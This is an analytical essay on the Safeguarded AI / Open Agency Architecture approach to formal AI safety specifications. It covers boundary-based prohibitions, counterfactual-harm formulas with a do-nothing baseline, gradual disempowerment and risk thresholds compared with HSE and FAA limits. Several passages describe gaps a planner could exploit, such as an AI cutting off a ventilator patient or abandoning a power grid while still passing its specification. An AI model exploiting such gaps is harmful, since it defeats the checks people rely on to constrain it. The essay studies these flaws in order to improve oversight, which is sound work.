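P(*C*) ≤ P(*C* | *N*) + δ.

The verifier controls only δ. If δ is 0.001 and the chance of catastrophe with every feature near zero is 0.02, the bound is 0.021. A stronger proof that lowers δ to 0.0001 reduces the bound only to 0.0201. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from harms that the list omits, and people have to estimate that risk by judgement.

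The hearing analogy works because loud sound damages the ear through one measurable physical quantity, whatever the music. Killing people by force is similar, since every method has to do something to their bodies. The analogy is weaker for harms that build up over time. Even for noise, workplace limits specify hours of exposure as well as decibels. The formula above uses only the peak level, so it would miss damage from a long shift just under the limit.

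As for feasibility, a system that does nothing will keep its own effects near zero. Dalrymple, commenting as davidad, said the approach was most likely to fail through paralysis. He thought a specification could still allow some valuable and ambitious tasks. His example was robots that install solar panels without damaging animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only from a highly structured script. He also conceded that such tasks may not be enough to end the acute risk period. The feasibility premise therefore lacks an example on the scale the OAA was designed for.

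### What boundaries leave out, and what goes back in

*Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* sums up the appeal of boundaries: "If your physical boundary isn’t violated, you don’t die." This is medically false, and Dalrymple did not rely on it. He told Kolly and Segerie that the OAA probably could not ensure that people don't die of cancer, because cancer occurs inside the boundary and intervening there would conflict with preserving it. The list of prohibitions could cover violence and pandemics, because both reach people from outside.

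The division is less clear in practice. Some cancers begin when something enters the body, such as inhaled asbestos, and a rule about what enters the body would cover those. Conversely, a commenter observed that viruses generally enter a cell because it lets them in, much as it lets in nutrients, and not by breaking through its membrane. If so, a rule at the scale of cells could not distinguish a virus from a nutrient without some further fact about what is good for the cell. The pandemic rule therefore has to refer to disease in whole people, which requires the modellers to include some medical knowledge in the model.

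The cancer gap is tolerable for the sufficiency premise, because cancer kills millions of people but has never threatened to kill everyone. Hunger is a more serious problem, because a system could starve the world with every boundary feature at zero. When another commenter asked whether destroying all of someone's food sources without touching their body would pierce their boundary, Dalrymple answered "almost surely not". He therefore wanted to specify a handful of "constructive goals" as well, including clean water, sustenance and a hospitable atmosphere. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* he also agreed that clean water, clean air and a tractably small set of other items would probably need separate treatment.

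These additions have the same mathematical form as the prohibitions. Suppose everyone should have at least 50 litres of water a day, and let *W*(τ) be the daily supply, in litres, to the worst-supplied person. The feature is min(0, *W*(τ) − 50), which never rises above zero. If a drought has reduced a village to 30 litres a head and the AI's building work takes another 5, each person has 25 litres and the feature is −25.

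Whether this amounts to a prohibition depends on how much of the 25-litre shortfall the system is responsible for. According to a footnote to the 2022 post, only the effects of the system's own actions would count for an initial fixed period, while it builds planetary-scale infrastructure. During that period, the system would be responsible for only 5 litres and could satisfy the rule by leaving the water alone. When the period ends, the same formula makes it responsible for all 25, including the 20 lost to drought, so the rule becomes a duty to supply water.

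Duties can conflict in a way that prohibitions mostly do not. A system judged only on its own effects can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing. If it must supply two villages with water, however, it may have to take water for one from the other's river, and somebody has to decide whose supply falls. The OAA would normally leave such choices to bargaining among stakeholders, but requiring a minimum water supply moves some of them into the safety specification.

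It might also be hard to keep the number of additions small. Clean water is a narrow item, but Dalrymple's 2022 example of a baseline minimum was that everyone should have enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. That covers housing, energy and income, and arguably cancer treatment for someone who was already receiving chemotherapy. This broader minimum makes the list more convincing as protection against catastrophe, but much less like the decibel rule.

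A short list of prohibitions also leaves a gap around persuasion. Dalrymple said that ordinary speech does not pierce a boundary, because it arrives through a channel that the model of a person already includes. He said it is "definitely not" a violation to offer someone a bad trade knowing that an advertisement they have just seen will make them accept it. If the person offering the trade also showed the advertisement, his answer was "maybe", depending on whether the advertisement worked like ordinary human influence or was an unprecedented superstimulus. He called this "a weak point" and added that the existing patterns in advertising are already pretty bad.

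One of his suggested repairs is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Human-level AIs in a sandbox would check each proposed action and reject any that carried a meaningful message. The ban is short and easy to understand, as the hypothesis requires, but it would rule out the highly persuasive chatbot that Kolly and Segerie listed as a possible way to end the acute risk period. If it also covered the narrow policies, they could not converse with patients, one of the small tasks that Kolly and Segerie gave them.

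### Losing influence one voluntary step at a time

The claim that a short list of prohibitions is enough is hardest to defend in a case that involves no deception and no intruder. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that small improvements in AI could cause humanity to permanently lose control of its future, even if AI systems make no coordinated bid for power. Nora Ammann of Safeguarded AI is a co-author.

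The argument starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Another is that the systems depend on people to do the work. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century. A government that needs its citizens' taxes and labour has a reason to keep them alive and reasonably content. If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens. People also become less able to steer these systems, because a strike achieves little when the employer can operate without the strikers.

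In a town going through this process, an accounting firm might replace half its staff with AI because its rivals have done so and charge less. Its clients like the lower fees. Teenagers see the job losses and don't train as accountants, so few people would be qualified if anyone later decided to bring human accountants back. The council, which now gets most of its revenue from a data centre, lets an AI draft the budget and holds fewer of the public meetings that hardly anyone attended. Nobody has entered a body, stolen a password or broken a contract, so every boundary feature is still at zero.

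Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes of this. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. Floors under water and food, if enforced, address much of that danger. In relative disempowerment, people may remain rich by today's standards, living on dividends or a basic income, but they lose their say in what the economy produces and where it is going. The floors don't prevent this loss of influence and may even make it more comfortable.

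Whether relative disempowerment refutes the premise depends on what existential safety means. If it means only that humanity survives, as the lower end of Dalrymple's scale suggests, then a well-fed but powerless humanity is safe. Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe in itself. The OAA is supposed to end the danger of permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so its purpose requires the broader meaning. Under that meaning, a list of boundaries and material floors is not enough.

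Someone could add a feature for human influence to the list. It would fit most obviously under the third wrong that Dalrymple wanted to prevent, excluding humans from cooperation, which is also the one he had worked out least. But the feature would have to forbid some choices that people make freely. Stopping the accounting firm from buying software, or its clients from choosing the cheaper service, looks like the interference with autonomy that boundaries are meant to prevent. Yet if the list permits every individual choice, it doesn't limit their combined effect on human influence.

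A rule applied to one system's plan can also miss the cause of a harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a multi-agent, non-linear risk, in which no single agent causes a single defining event. It therefore places much of the risk management downstream, in how society integrates AI and meets people's economic needs. Hundreds of ordinary commercial products could cause the town's decline without an OAA system contributing to it.

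Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual story shows society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that its feedback loops only reinforce the danger, whereas real societies interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. People might react to the expectation of advanced AI long before it takes their jobs, and their reactions could redirect or reverse the trend.

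This is a good reason not to treat the decline as the default future, but it is less useful as a defence of the list. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that companies enriched by AI would use their wealth to influence the state and the culture that people would need in order to resist. Jedlička expects major social conflict, which could also end badly. And if humanity's safety depends on organised opposition, people must keep the means to organise, which a list of bodily boundaries and water supplies does not protect.

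### Whether any finite list could be enough

A more general objection applies to lists of any length. The critic who mentioned Hitler argued that no finite set of rules would ensure existential safety, and that following a rule such as "don't interfere with others' boundaries" could lead to a dystopia. In his example, AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive, all without touching anyone. A defender of boundaries replied that an AI which promised its support and then withdrew it would be stealing something from the people who had relied on the promise. This reply only works if someone had obtained a promise, and a firm that merely sold a service by the month would not have made one.

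A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* posed the worry as a dilemma. With a narrow definition of a boundary, it is easy to describe ways of torturing or destroying someone without piercing it. If the definition is broad enough to rule out all of these, people will pierce one another's boundaries constantly, and the rule will depend mainly on implied consent to separate acceptable piercings from harmful ones. Another participant objected that the commenter had asserted this without a step-by-step argument. That objection is fair, though the starvation case fits the point about narrow definitions well.

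Even a sound version of the objection would show only that the list permits a dystopia, whereas the hypothesis concerns how probable one is. That depends on who or what chooses among the permitted plans. A planner hostile to humanity would look for the gaps. In the OAA, stakeholders choose through a bargain. Few of them would knowingly pick the future in which maintenance stops, but they are much more likely to pick cheap accounting. A list with gaps therefore protects better against outcomes that everyone would recognise as terrible than against outcomes reached through a series of attractive offers.

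Dalrymple also proposed a more general safeguard, which penalises a plan for changing the world more than its goal requires. The penalty depends on how much the futures the plan would produce differ from a baseline, made up of the futures expected without the plan in which the goal happens to be met. A plan that supplies a region with water by moving everyone into one city would incur a large penalty, even though no rule mentions relocation, because the result would be very different from the futures in which the region simply has enough water. But if the expected futures already contain a gradual loss of human influence, a plan that goes along with that loss incurs no penalty.

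The remaining defence of the claim is that each policy has a time limit. Dalrymple was optimistic about finding prohibitions that would ensure safety for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. A finite list can also grow, because people can add a missing prohibition each time a week-long policy ends.

This answers the objection well for harms that people notice quickly and can undo, but deleting a policy doesn't bring back a drained aquifer or a generation of accountants. It is also unclear how long the arrangement would have to last. A reviewer commenting on Kolly and Segerie's explanation understood the proposal as a stable end state, because it offers no safe way to automate the safety research that would replace it. If so, the weekly renewals could continue for decades.

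Slow harms can pass every one of those renewals. Suppose labour's share of the economy, a rough measure of human influence, starts at 60% and shrinks by a tenth each year. It falls to about 21% after ten years and 2.5% after thirty. But by the first weekly review it has fallen by only 0.12 percentage points, which is easy to dismiss as noise. If every review compares the world with the week before, none will show a decline large enough to seem worth stopping. A comparison with a fixed starting date would reveal the decline, if human influence was on the list and somebody had decided how much of it people should keep.

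## Which harms count as the AI's own

A comparison with a fixed starting date makes the system answerable for everything that has changed since then, whoever changed it. The 2024 thesis compares a plan instead with what would have happened had the AI done nothing. Its sample specification, in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), limits the probability that an AI controller harms somebody who would otherwise have been safe:

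E over ω ∼ Ω of [ ∃*v* : *V*, Harmed(*v*)(WorldModel(*S* ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(*v*)(WorldModel(*S* ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴

- *S* is a slot in the world-model that takes a controller. One run of the model fills it with the AI, and the other fills it with DoNothing, a controller that never acts.
- ω is a complete account of how everything left to chance turns out, such as the weather and which components fail. Ω is the space of these possibilities, with their probabilities.
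- WorldModel(…)(ω) is the single trajectory that follows from one controller and one ω. Harmed(*v*) is either true or false of that trajectory.
- ∃*v* : *V* requires at least one person *v* who comes to harm in the AI's run and (∧) does not (¬) in the do-nothing run.
- E averages over ω, counting 1 if there is such a person and 0 if there isn't. The result is the probability that the AI has at least one victim, which must stay below an illustrative one in ten thousand.

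One victim is enough to count against a plan, so further victims make no difference. A plan with a 0.00005 chance of killing a million people passes, while a plan certain to injure one person fails. A person also either counts as harmed or doesn't, so if "harmed" covers everything from a broken arm to death, the AI could kill someone whose arm would have broken anyway without creating a victim. The specification therefore needs a separate clause for each grade of harm, and each clause needs a deadline because everyone eventually dies in the do-nothing run.

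### Running the same chance events twice

Both halves of the condition use the same ω, so the world-model has to show what happens to each person under each controller in the same storm, with the same failed components. Separate statistics for outcomes with and without the AI are not enough. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive. But the first treatment kills no one, whereas half of those killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it.

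The 10% comes from a structural causal model, in which each variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and a noise term that represents chance. Keeping the noise (ω in the thesis's formula) the same and changing only the treatment shows what would have happened to the same patient.

Survival rates alone leave a wide range for the share of patients who die because of a treatment. If 50% survive without it and 80% survive with it, that share could be anything from zero to 20%. A randomised trial cannot narrow this range, because no patient is in both arms. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) explain in *Counterfactual Harm* that a trial identifies the distribution of outcomes in each arm but not the joint distribution, and that the assumptions needed to identify the joint distribution cannot be tested, even in principle. If a credal set contained every joint distribution that fits the data, its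 worst member would put the share at 20%, which is two thousand times the limit in the thesis's example. To narrow the range, the modellers have to know something about the mechanism, such as which patients' livers can tolerate the drug.

This choice of model can decide whether a city-wide plan passes. Suppose an AI retimes the traffic lights, and expected road deaths over the next month fall from ten to eight. If crashes depend only on which drivers are careless, the people who die are among those who would have died anyway, and the AI has no victims. But if a delay of a few seconds changes which cars meet at a junction, nearly all of the dead are people who would have lived under the old timings. If the deaths are independent, the probability of at least one victim is then about 1 − e⁻⁸, or 0.9997. Both models fit the same accident statistics. The second is closer to how crashes happen,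 but using it would rule out almost any plan that affects millions of people, including plans that make everyone safer.

Kolly and Segerie give the example of a rule against raising anyone's probability of dying, which avoids this result. If the new timings lower every resident's risk, they satisfy the rule regardless of who crashes. Checking this requires only two probabilities per person and no replay. However, the rule permits the treatment that kills 20% of patients, because it lowers each patient's risk of death from 50% to 20%. The rule protects people's overall chances but offers less protection against harm that the system itself causes.

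### Ten saved and one killed

Suppose an AI's flood plan for a town of 1,000 people saves ten of them but drowns one person who would have stayed dry.

| Without the AI | With the AI | People | Victims counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 980 | 0 |
| Harmed | Safe | 10 | 0 |
| Harmed | Harmed | 9 | 0 |
| Safe | Harmed | 1 | 1 |

The plan reduces the total number harmed from 19 to 10, so a comparison of harm rates favours it, but the thesis's condition depends only on the last row. If the plan has this result for every ω, the probability of a victim is 1 and the plan would fail even if it saved five hundred people.

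Unlike the thesis's formula, the approach of Richens and colleagues allows some trade between harm and benefit. They prove that an action's change in expected utility, compared with a default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. The designer can then give harm an extra weight, λ. If each life counts as one unit, the flood plan scores 10 − (1 + λ), so it is worth carrying out when λ is below 9.

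How much benefit is lost by avoiding harm depends on the task. Richens and colleagues tested their method on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. Compared with the dose that had the greatest average effect, a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the benefit. However, the harm figures depend on assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which the trials could not test. Doctors can also lower a dose in small steps, whereas a slightly smaller flood barrier might still cause people to drown.

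### Victims who would have died anyway

The thesis's condition resembles philosophers' counterfactual comparative account of harm, which Richens and colleagues describe as the most widely accepted definition. On this account, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off had the agent not performed it. The account has trouble with victims who face two causes of death. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) includes the standard example, in which Jim is stabbed and poisoned, and dies. If an AI stabs Jim after a human enemy has poisoned him, he also dies in the do-nothing run, so he does not count as the AI's victim.

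This is a case of preemption, in which one cause acts before the other can take effect. In overdetermination, both causes operate at once, as when two fatal shots hit someone together. Two certified systems could jointly kill people this way. If each plans to release a lethal dose of a chemical into the same reservoir, and each world-model correctly predicts the other release, both plans pass because either dose alone would have been enough to kill.

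Researchers who study the causes of particular events handle this problem by holding some of the facts fixed. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* gives the example of Alice, who has bad credit. A lender refuses her a loan because she is a woman, without checking her credit. Had she been a man, the lender would have checked her credit and refused the loan anyway, so on a simple comparison her gender made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that she failed no check, changing her gender gets her the loan, so her gender was a cause of the refusal. In Jim's case, the fact to hold fixed is that the poison had not yet taken effect.

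*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) replaces a single action in a history with "noOp", which does nothing. The rest of the history may then be impossible, since a robot that never picked up a vial cannot put it down. Even if the new history is possible, the effect may still occur because the preempted cause takes over, so the paper proposes a modified test. The thesis avoids impossible histories by replacing the whole controller, but that doesn't resolve Jim's case.

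Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a rival definition, which requires the action to have caused the bad outcome and compares that outcome with a default level of utility. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition can attribute harm to harmless actions and is intractable except in simple causal models. For difficult cases, they prefer to count only the effects along chosen causal paths. Dalrymple's revised text of the thesis refers readers to Halpern's work but does not adopt a definition from it. With either approach, the specification's reviewers would have to agree on which facts to hold fixed or which paths to count.

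They could at least see these choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI's expected harm using the AI's own internal model, whereas the OAA would use the world-model that people have reviewed. If the specification didn't count Jim's death as a harm caused by the AI, a reviewer could find out why.

### When doing nothing causes a blackout

One possible early application in ARIA's thesis is real-time power dispatch, which keeps electricity supply matched to demand. If a dispatch controller did nothing, the region could soon black out, and a patient on a home ventilator would die. The patient therefore cannot count as the AI's victim, so the AI could cut off the patient's electricity to save money and still pass. It could also abandon the grid altogether, since that is what DoNothing does. The AI in the previous section's dystopia, which runs the whole economy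 and then stops maintaining it, would pass for the same reason.

Richens and colleagues argue that the comparison should be with a default action or policy that suits the case. For a medicine, the default might be a placebo, and for a negligent medical decision it would be standard clinical practice. The thesis contains two candidates for the grid. One is the existing controller, because ARIA wanted application areas where people already had some way of managing the problem. The other is a backup controller that takes over when the main one fails verification. The original thesis describes this backup in a footnote, and Dalrymple's revised text includes it among its technical objectives. If either candidate replaced DoNothing as the default, the ventilator patient would count as a victim.

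The same problem arises in research on AI side effects, which aims to stop learning agents from damaging things that their reward functions omit. One common baseline is the world in which the agent never acted. If an agent is penalised for any departure from that world and it cures a patient who would have died, it has a reason to let the patient die afterwards, because this restores the baseline. The thesis's formula does not penalise rescues, so it gives the AI no such reason, but it also would not count the later death as a harm by the AI.

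Another baseline from this research compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. The cured patient is safe in this baseline, so killing them counts as the AI's harm. But the grid already depends on the AI, so this baseline includes a blackout. The table compares these baselines with a competent backup, assuming that the old control room would still be running the grid if the AI had never arrived.

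| What the AI does | AI never deployed | AI stops now | Backup takes over now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills a patient it cured earlier | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| The same, if the patient would have died without the cure | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| Cuts off the ventilator patient | Counted | Not counted | Counted |
| Abandons the grid | Counted | Not counted | Counted |
| Stabs a man who is dying of poison | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

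Using the backup as the baseline gives the most sensible answers, but someone has to decide how well the backup should perform. If it performs as well as a first-rate power company, the AI becomes responsible for every injury that such a company would have prevented. The stakeholders' bargain also needs its own baseline, the disagreement point, which describes what happens if they reach no deal. This may differ from the backup.

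A baseline that moves each time a new policy replaces an old one creates another difficulty. Sawant and Stensrud illustrate it with invented trials of treatments for latent tuberculosis:

- Without treatment, one-sixth of patients die within a year and the rest still have latent disease.
- Strong antibiotics cure half of the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis.
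- Weak antibiotics cure one-sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form.

At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet between two-thirds and five-sixths do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A doctor who switched whenever benefit was at least as likely as harm would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud propose comparing expected utilities, which cannot produce such a cycle. But if every life counts equally, that method would also approve the flood plan that saves ten people and drowns one.

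The thesis's rule is much less vulnerable to this problem because its limit is low. Suppose policy C harms someone who would have been safe under policy A. Either policy B would have harmed that person too, or C harms someone who would have been safe under B. The probability that changing from A to C creates a victim is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities for changing from A to B and from B to C. If each is below 0.0001, the total is below 0.0002. This bound holds only if "doing nothing" at the second change means keeping B rather than switching everything off.

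### Harms the AI lets happen

Suppose a drone carrying a life jacket flies over a drowning child and does not drop it. The child would have drowned without the drone too, so the child does not count as the drone's victim. The thesis's condition does not require an AI to rescue anyone, even when all of humanity is in danger. If a rogue AI kills everyone while the safeguarded system balances the power grid, the safeguarded system has still met its specification, provided the rogue AI would have killed everyone anyway.

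Dalrymple's 2022 post exempts the system from responsibility for harms it did not cause, but only while it builds its initial infrastructure. Without the exemption, the system would be responsible from the first day for violence and disease that no policy could stop immediately. The sample formula in the 2024 thesis puts no time limit on the exemption, so the AI is never responsible for harms it merely fails to prevent. That is reasonable for a grid controller, but for a system meant to end the acute risk period, another part of the specification, such as Dalrymple's constructive goals, would have to supply the duty to prevent harm.

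The choice of default can also create a duty to rescue. Richens and colleagues ask whether Asimov's law against letting humanity come to harm "by inaction" is about causing harm or failing to help. On their definition of harm, the answer depends on the default. If the default is what a competent lifeguard would do, a drone that flies past a drowning child harms the child.

The revised thesis adds regret calculations to the operations that a specification language might need. Regret is the shortfall from the best available choice, so a limit on regret could cover the drone's failure to drop the life jacket. But the thesis also says that specifications within the programme should focus on harm caused from inside the system, which would exclude the child's drowning.

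In the May 2026 version of the thesis, Ammann keeps the original comparison. Her example specification limits the likelihood of harm relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. She also still lists energy dispatch as a possible application, but she does not define what doing nothing would mean for a grid that the AI already runs.

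## How much risk of a violation to tolerate

The sample formula in the 2024 thesis ends with an illustrative limit of 10⁻⁴ on the probability of a violation. A hard constraint needs a limit above zero because any plan that acts on the world carries a small risk of harming somebody. For example, a drone delivering insulin may lose a rotor over a busy pavement. A specification that forbade every positive probability of a violation would rule out this delivery and every other such plan.

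Let *B* be the event that a plan π violates a protected boundary, *K* the credal set, and ε the tolerance. The constraint is then

max over *P* ∈ *K* of *P*(*B* | π) ≤ ε.

The vaccine factory passed this test with several seal suppliers, when its worst-case leak probability was 0.0009 and ε was 0.001. It would fail if ε were 0.0001. The verifier can use an upper bound instead of the exact maximum, because if the bound is below ε, so is the true maximum. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) presents a way to compute a guaranteed upper bound on the greatest probability of an event over a credal set, and in its experiments the bound was often nearly tight. If the bound is loose, the verifier will reject some safe plans.

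Dalrymple also wanted the limit to hold for every plausible starting condition. Suppose a grid controller has a 0.005 chance of electrocuting somebody on a day with an ice storm and almost no chance on other days. If 1% of days have ice storms, the average risk is about 0.00005 a day, which is below a tolerance of 0.0001. The controller still fails because its risk on icy days exceeds that limit. Dalrymple contrasted this with ordinary evaluations, in which testers put a finite set of questions to a model and release it if the share of unsafe answers is low enough. The result of such an evaluation depends on which questions the testers thought to ask.

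### "Anyone" and "each person"

The thesis's formula limits the probability that the AI harms anyone at all, whereas Kolly and Segerie's rule against raising anyone's chance of dying considers people one at a time. As caps with the same tolerance, the two wordings are

- collective: max over *P* ∈ *K* of *P*(at least one person is harmed | π) ≤ ε;
- individual: for every person *v*, max over *P* ∈ *K* of *P*(*v* is harmed | π) ≤ ε.

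In a city of 10 million people, an individual cap of 0.0001 on each person's risk allows 1,000 expected victims. A collective cap of 0.0001 on the chance that anyone is harmed is far stricter. If accidents strike people independently, it limits each resident's risk to about 10⁻¹¹. This limit would be about 10⁻⁷ in a village of 1,000 people, because the permitted risk per person shrinks as the population grows. A medical device could therefore pass in the village and fail in the city, even if it were equally safe for every patient.

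Three invented plans for the city show how the caps treat different patterns of death.

| Plan | Risk to each person | Chance of at least one death | Expected deaths | Individual cap | Collective cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small, independent accidents | 0.0001 | Almost 1 | 1,000 | Passes | Fails |
| One possible disaster that kills everyone | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | Passes | Passes |
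| One certain accident that kills a random resident | 0.0000001 | 1 | 1 | Passes | Fails |

Both caps together would still allow the disaster, so a specification also needs a limit that depends on how many people die at once.

The tension between the two wordings is old. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) discusses the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who studied which risks societies accept for the benefits of technology. Starr distinguished individual risk from societal risk and observed that the values behind them often conflict.

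### Risks that add up over time

A limit also needs a period. The thesis's sample formula doesn't include one, so its strictness depends on how long a plan lasts. With Kolly and Segerie's example of one week, ten years would take 520 plans. If each plan has a 0.0001 chance of a violation and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.051,

or about 5.1%. Dalrymple hoped that the whole effort could succeed in less than 15 years. Fifteen years would take 780 weekly plans, with a total risk of about 7.5%.

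The plans' risks may not be independent, since one mistake in the world-model could affect all of them. If violations always occurred together, the total risk over ten years would be only 0.01%. If no two ever occurred together, it would be 5.2%, the sum of the separate risks. Because the total can never exceed that sum, the coalition can set a risk budget for the whole programme and require the plans' tolerances to add up to no more than the budget. A ten-year budget of 0.0001, split equally, allows each weekly plan a risk of about 0.00000019.

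Each week's allowance must be divided further among the narrow policies that run within it. If they last a minute each and run one after another, a week contains 10,080 of them, and each may carry a risk of about 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹. If a thousand run side by side, each gets a thousandth of that. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes a guardrail that would estimate, at run time, a bound on the probability that an action violates a safety specification. The same arithmetic applies to this guardrail, because a cap on each action doesn't limit the total risk over a million actions unless the guardrail also keeps a running count.

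The budget must not be replenished after a week without a violation. Otherwise every week could start with the full 0.0001, and the ten-year risk would return to 5.1%. The budget can therefore run out. If the early plans use all of it, the system must stop acting, even in an emergency that a slightly risky plan could end. The budget will probably run out sooner than the real danger justifies, because each plan's worst-case risk is subtracted from it. A different model may give the worst case each week, although at most one of those models is correct.

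### Two acceptable risks that are unacceptable together

Philosophers have found a more basic difficulty with thresholds. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop him is to shoot him. He may intend to kill them or be innocent, and the moral theory they are examining absolutely forbids killing the innocent.

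Suppose the theory permits a shot when the chance of innocence is below 5%, and the chance here is 4%. A second skier, also with a 4% chance of being innocent, threatens another ten people. Each shot is permissible on its own, but the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the theory forbids shooting both. Someone is therefore allowed to rescue either group but not both, although nothing about either skier has changed.

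Michael Huemer (2010) argued in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that this trouble extends to any theory in which one kind of reason always outranks the others. If the rule applies only when a violation is certain, it almost never matters, because hardly anything is certain. If it forbids every risk of a violation, it is absurdly demanding. A threshold between these extremes produces pairs of actions like the two shots.

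In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick had already asked where such a threshold could come from. The "night watchman" AI of Dalrymple's 2022 tweet draws on the minimal state described in that book. Nozick defended strong individual rights and asked how small a probability of violating them is itself a violation. He considered lowering the permitted probability as the harm gets worse, so that an action would violate a person's rights once its expected harm to that person reached a fixed value. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny or a pin violates a right. The tradition therefore has no smallest harm from which to derive the fixed value, and Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled way for it to set a threshold. He then argued that a society may prohibit some risky activities if it compensates the people disadvantaged by the prohibition.

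The boundary constraint also doesn't specify how much risk of a violation to tolerate. A pinprick and a knife wound both cross the boundary of the skin, and the definition of a boundary doesn't set an acceptable probability for either.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch (2008) reply to Jackson and Smith that the prohibition protects each person separately. Shooting the second skier doesn't make it more likely that the first was innocent, so they see no reason to pool the two risks and conclude that both shots are permissible. In a safety specification, this view leads to a cap on the risk to each person. Its defenders have to accept the 1,000 expected victims in the city. They also need to add up risks to the same person, since a resident exposed to a 0.0001 risk every week for ten years has a 5.1% chance of being harmed.

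Another reply is that permission to do either of two things doesn't imply permission to do both. Someone with £100 can buy a £60 coat or £60 shoes but not both, and there is nothing paradoxical about that. A risk budget over the whole programme follows this reasoning by applying the prohibition to the programme, so whether a plan is acceptable depends on how much risk the other plans have used. The drawback is that an unrelated plan from years ago can block a good plan today. Someone must also decide where the programme ends, because two coalitions with separate budgets could together impose nearly twice the risk that either considers acceptable.

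Another option is to drop the threshold and weigh each risk against its benefits. If one shot is worth the risk, so is the other, which resolves the puzzle. But then a large enough benefit would justify a probable violation, so the constraint would no longer be hard.

### Limits for factories and aircraft

Regulators have long combined a hard limit with weighing costs and benefits. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by the UK's Health and Safety Executive in 2001, sorts risks of death into three bands.

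| Annual risk of death to one person | HSE's treatment |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable in return for benefits, if the operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The top limit gives every individual a minimum level of protection. In the middle band, HSE compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and may deliberately weight the comparison in favour of safety. The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the one for workers because it covers people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". A weekly individual cap of 0.0001 would be very lax by this standard, since it allows a risk of about 0.5% a year, roughly fifty times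 HSE's limit for the public.

HSE treats these figures as guidelines and says they rarely decide a case, since most industries do much better. Public concern can also matter more than the average risk. Gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million each year in the late 1990s, well inside the lowest band, but HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped safety checks.

For accidents that could kill many people at once, HSE uses frequency–fatality curves, or FN-curves, which plot the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people against *N*. HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. This limit came from a political judgment about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on them, and ministers judged the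 risk that remained after improvements to be just tolerable. HSE also treats everything one company controls at one location as a single activity, so the company cannot meet the limit by dividing a dangerous site into small units on paper. A planner could similarly try to meet a risk limit by splitting one risky plan into ten.

Aviation sets a separate limit for each level of severity. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aircraft, gives these approximate limits for failures of aircraft systems.

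| Class of failure | Typical effect on people | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The limit for catastrophic aircraft failures comes from a risk budget. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the original objective was less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ an hour. Dividing that by an assumed 100 failure conditions, each able to cause a fatal accident, gives a limit of 10⁻⁹ an hour for each. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each at its limit, the total risk would be ten times the objective.

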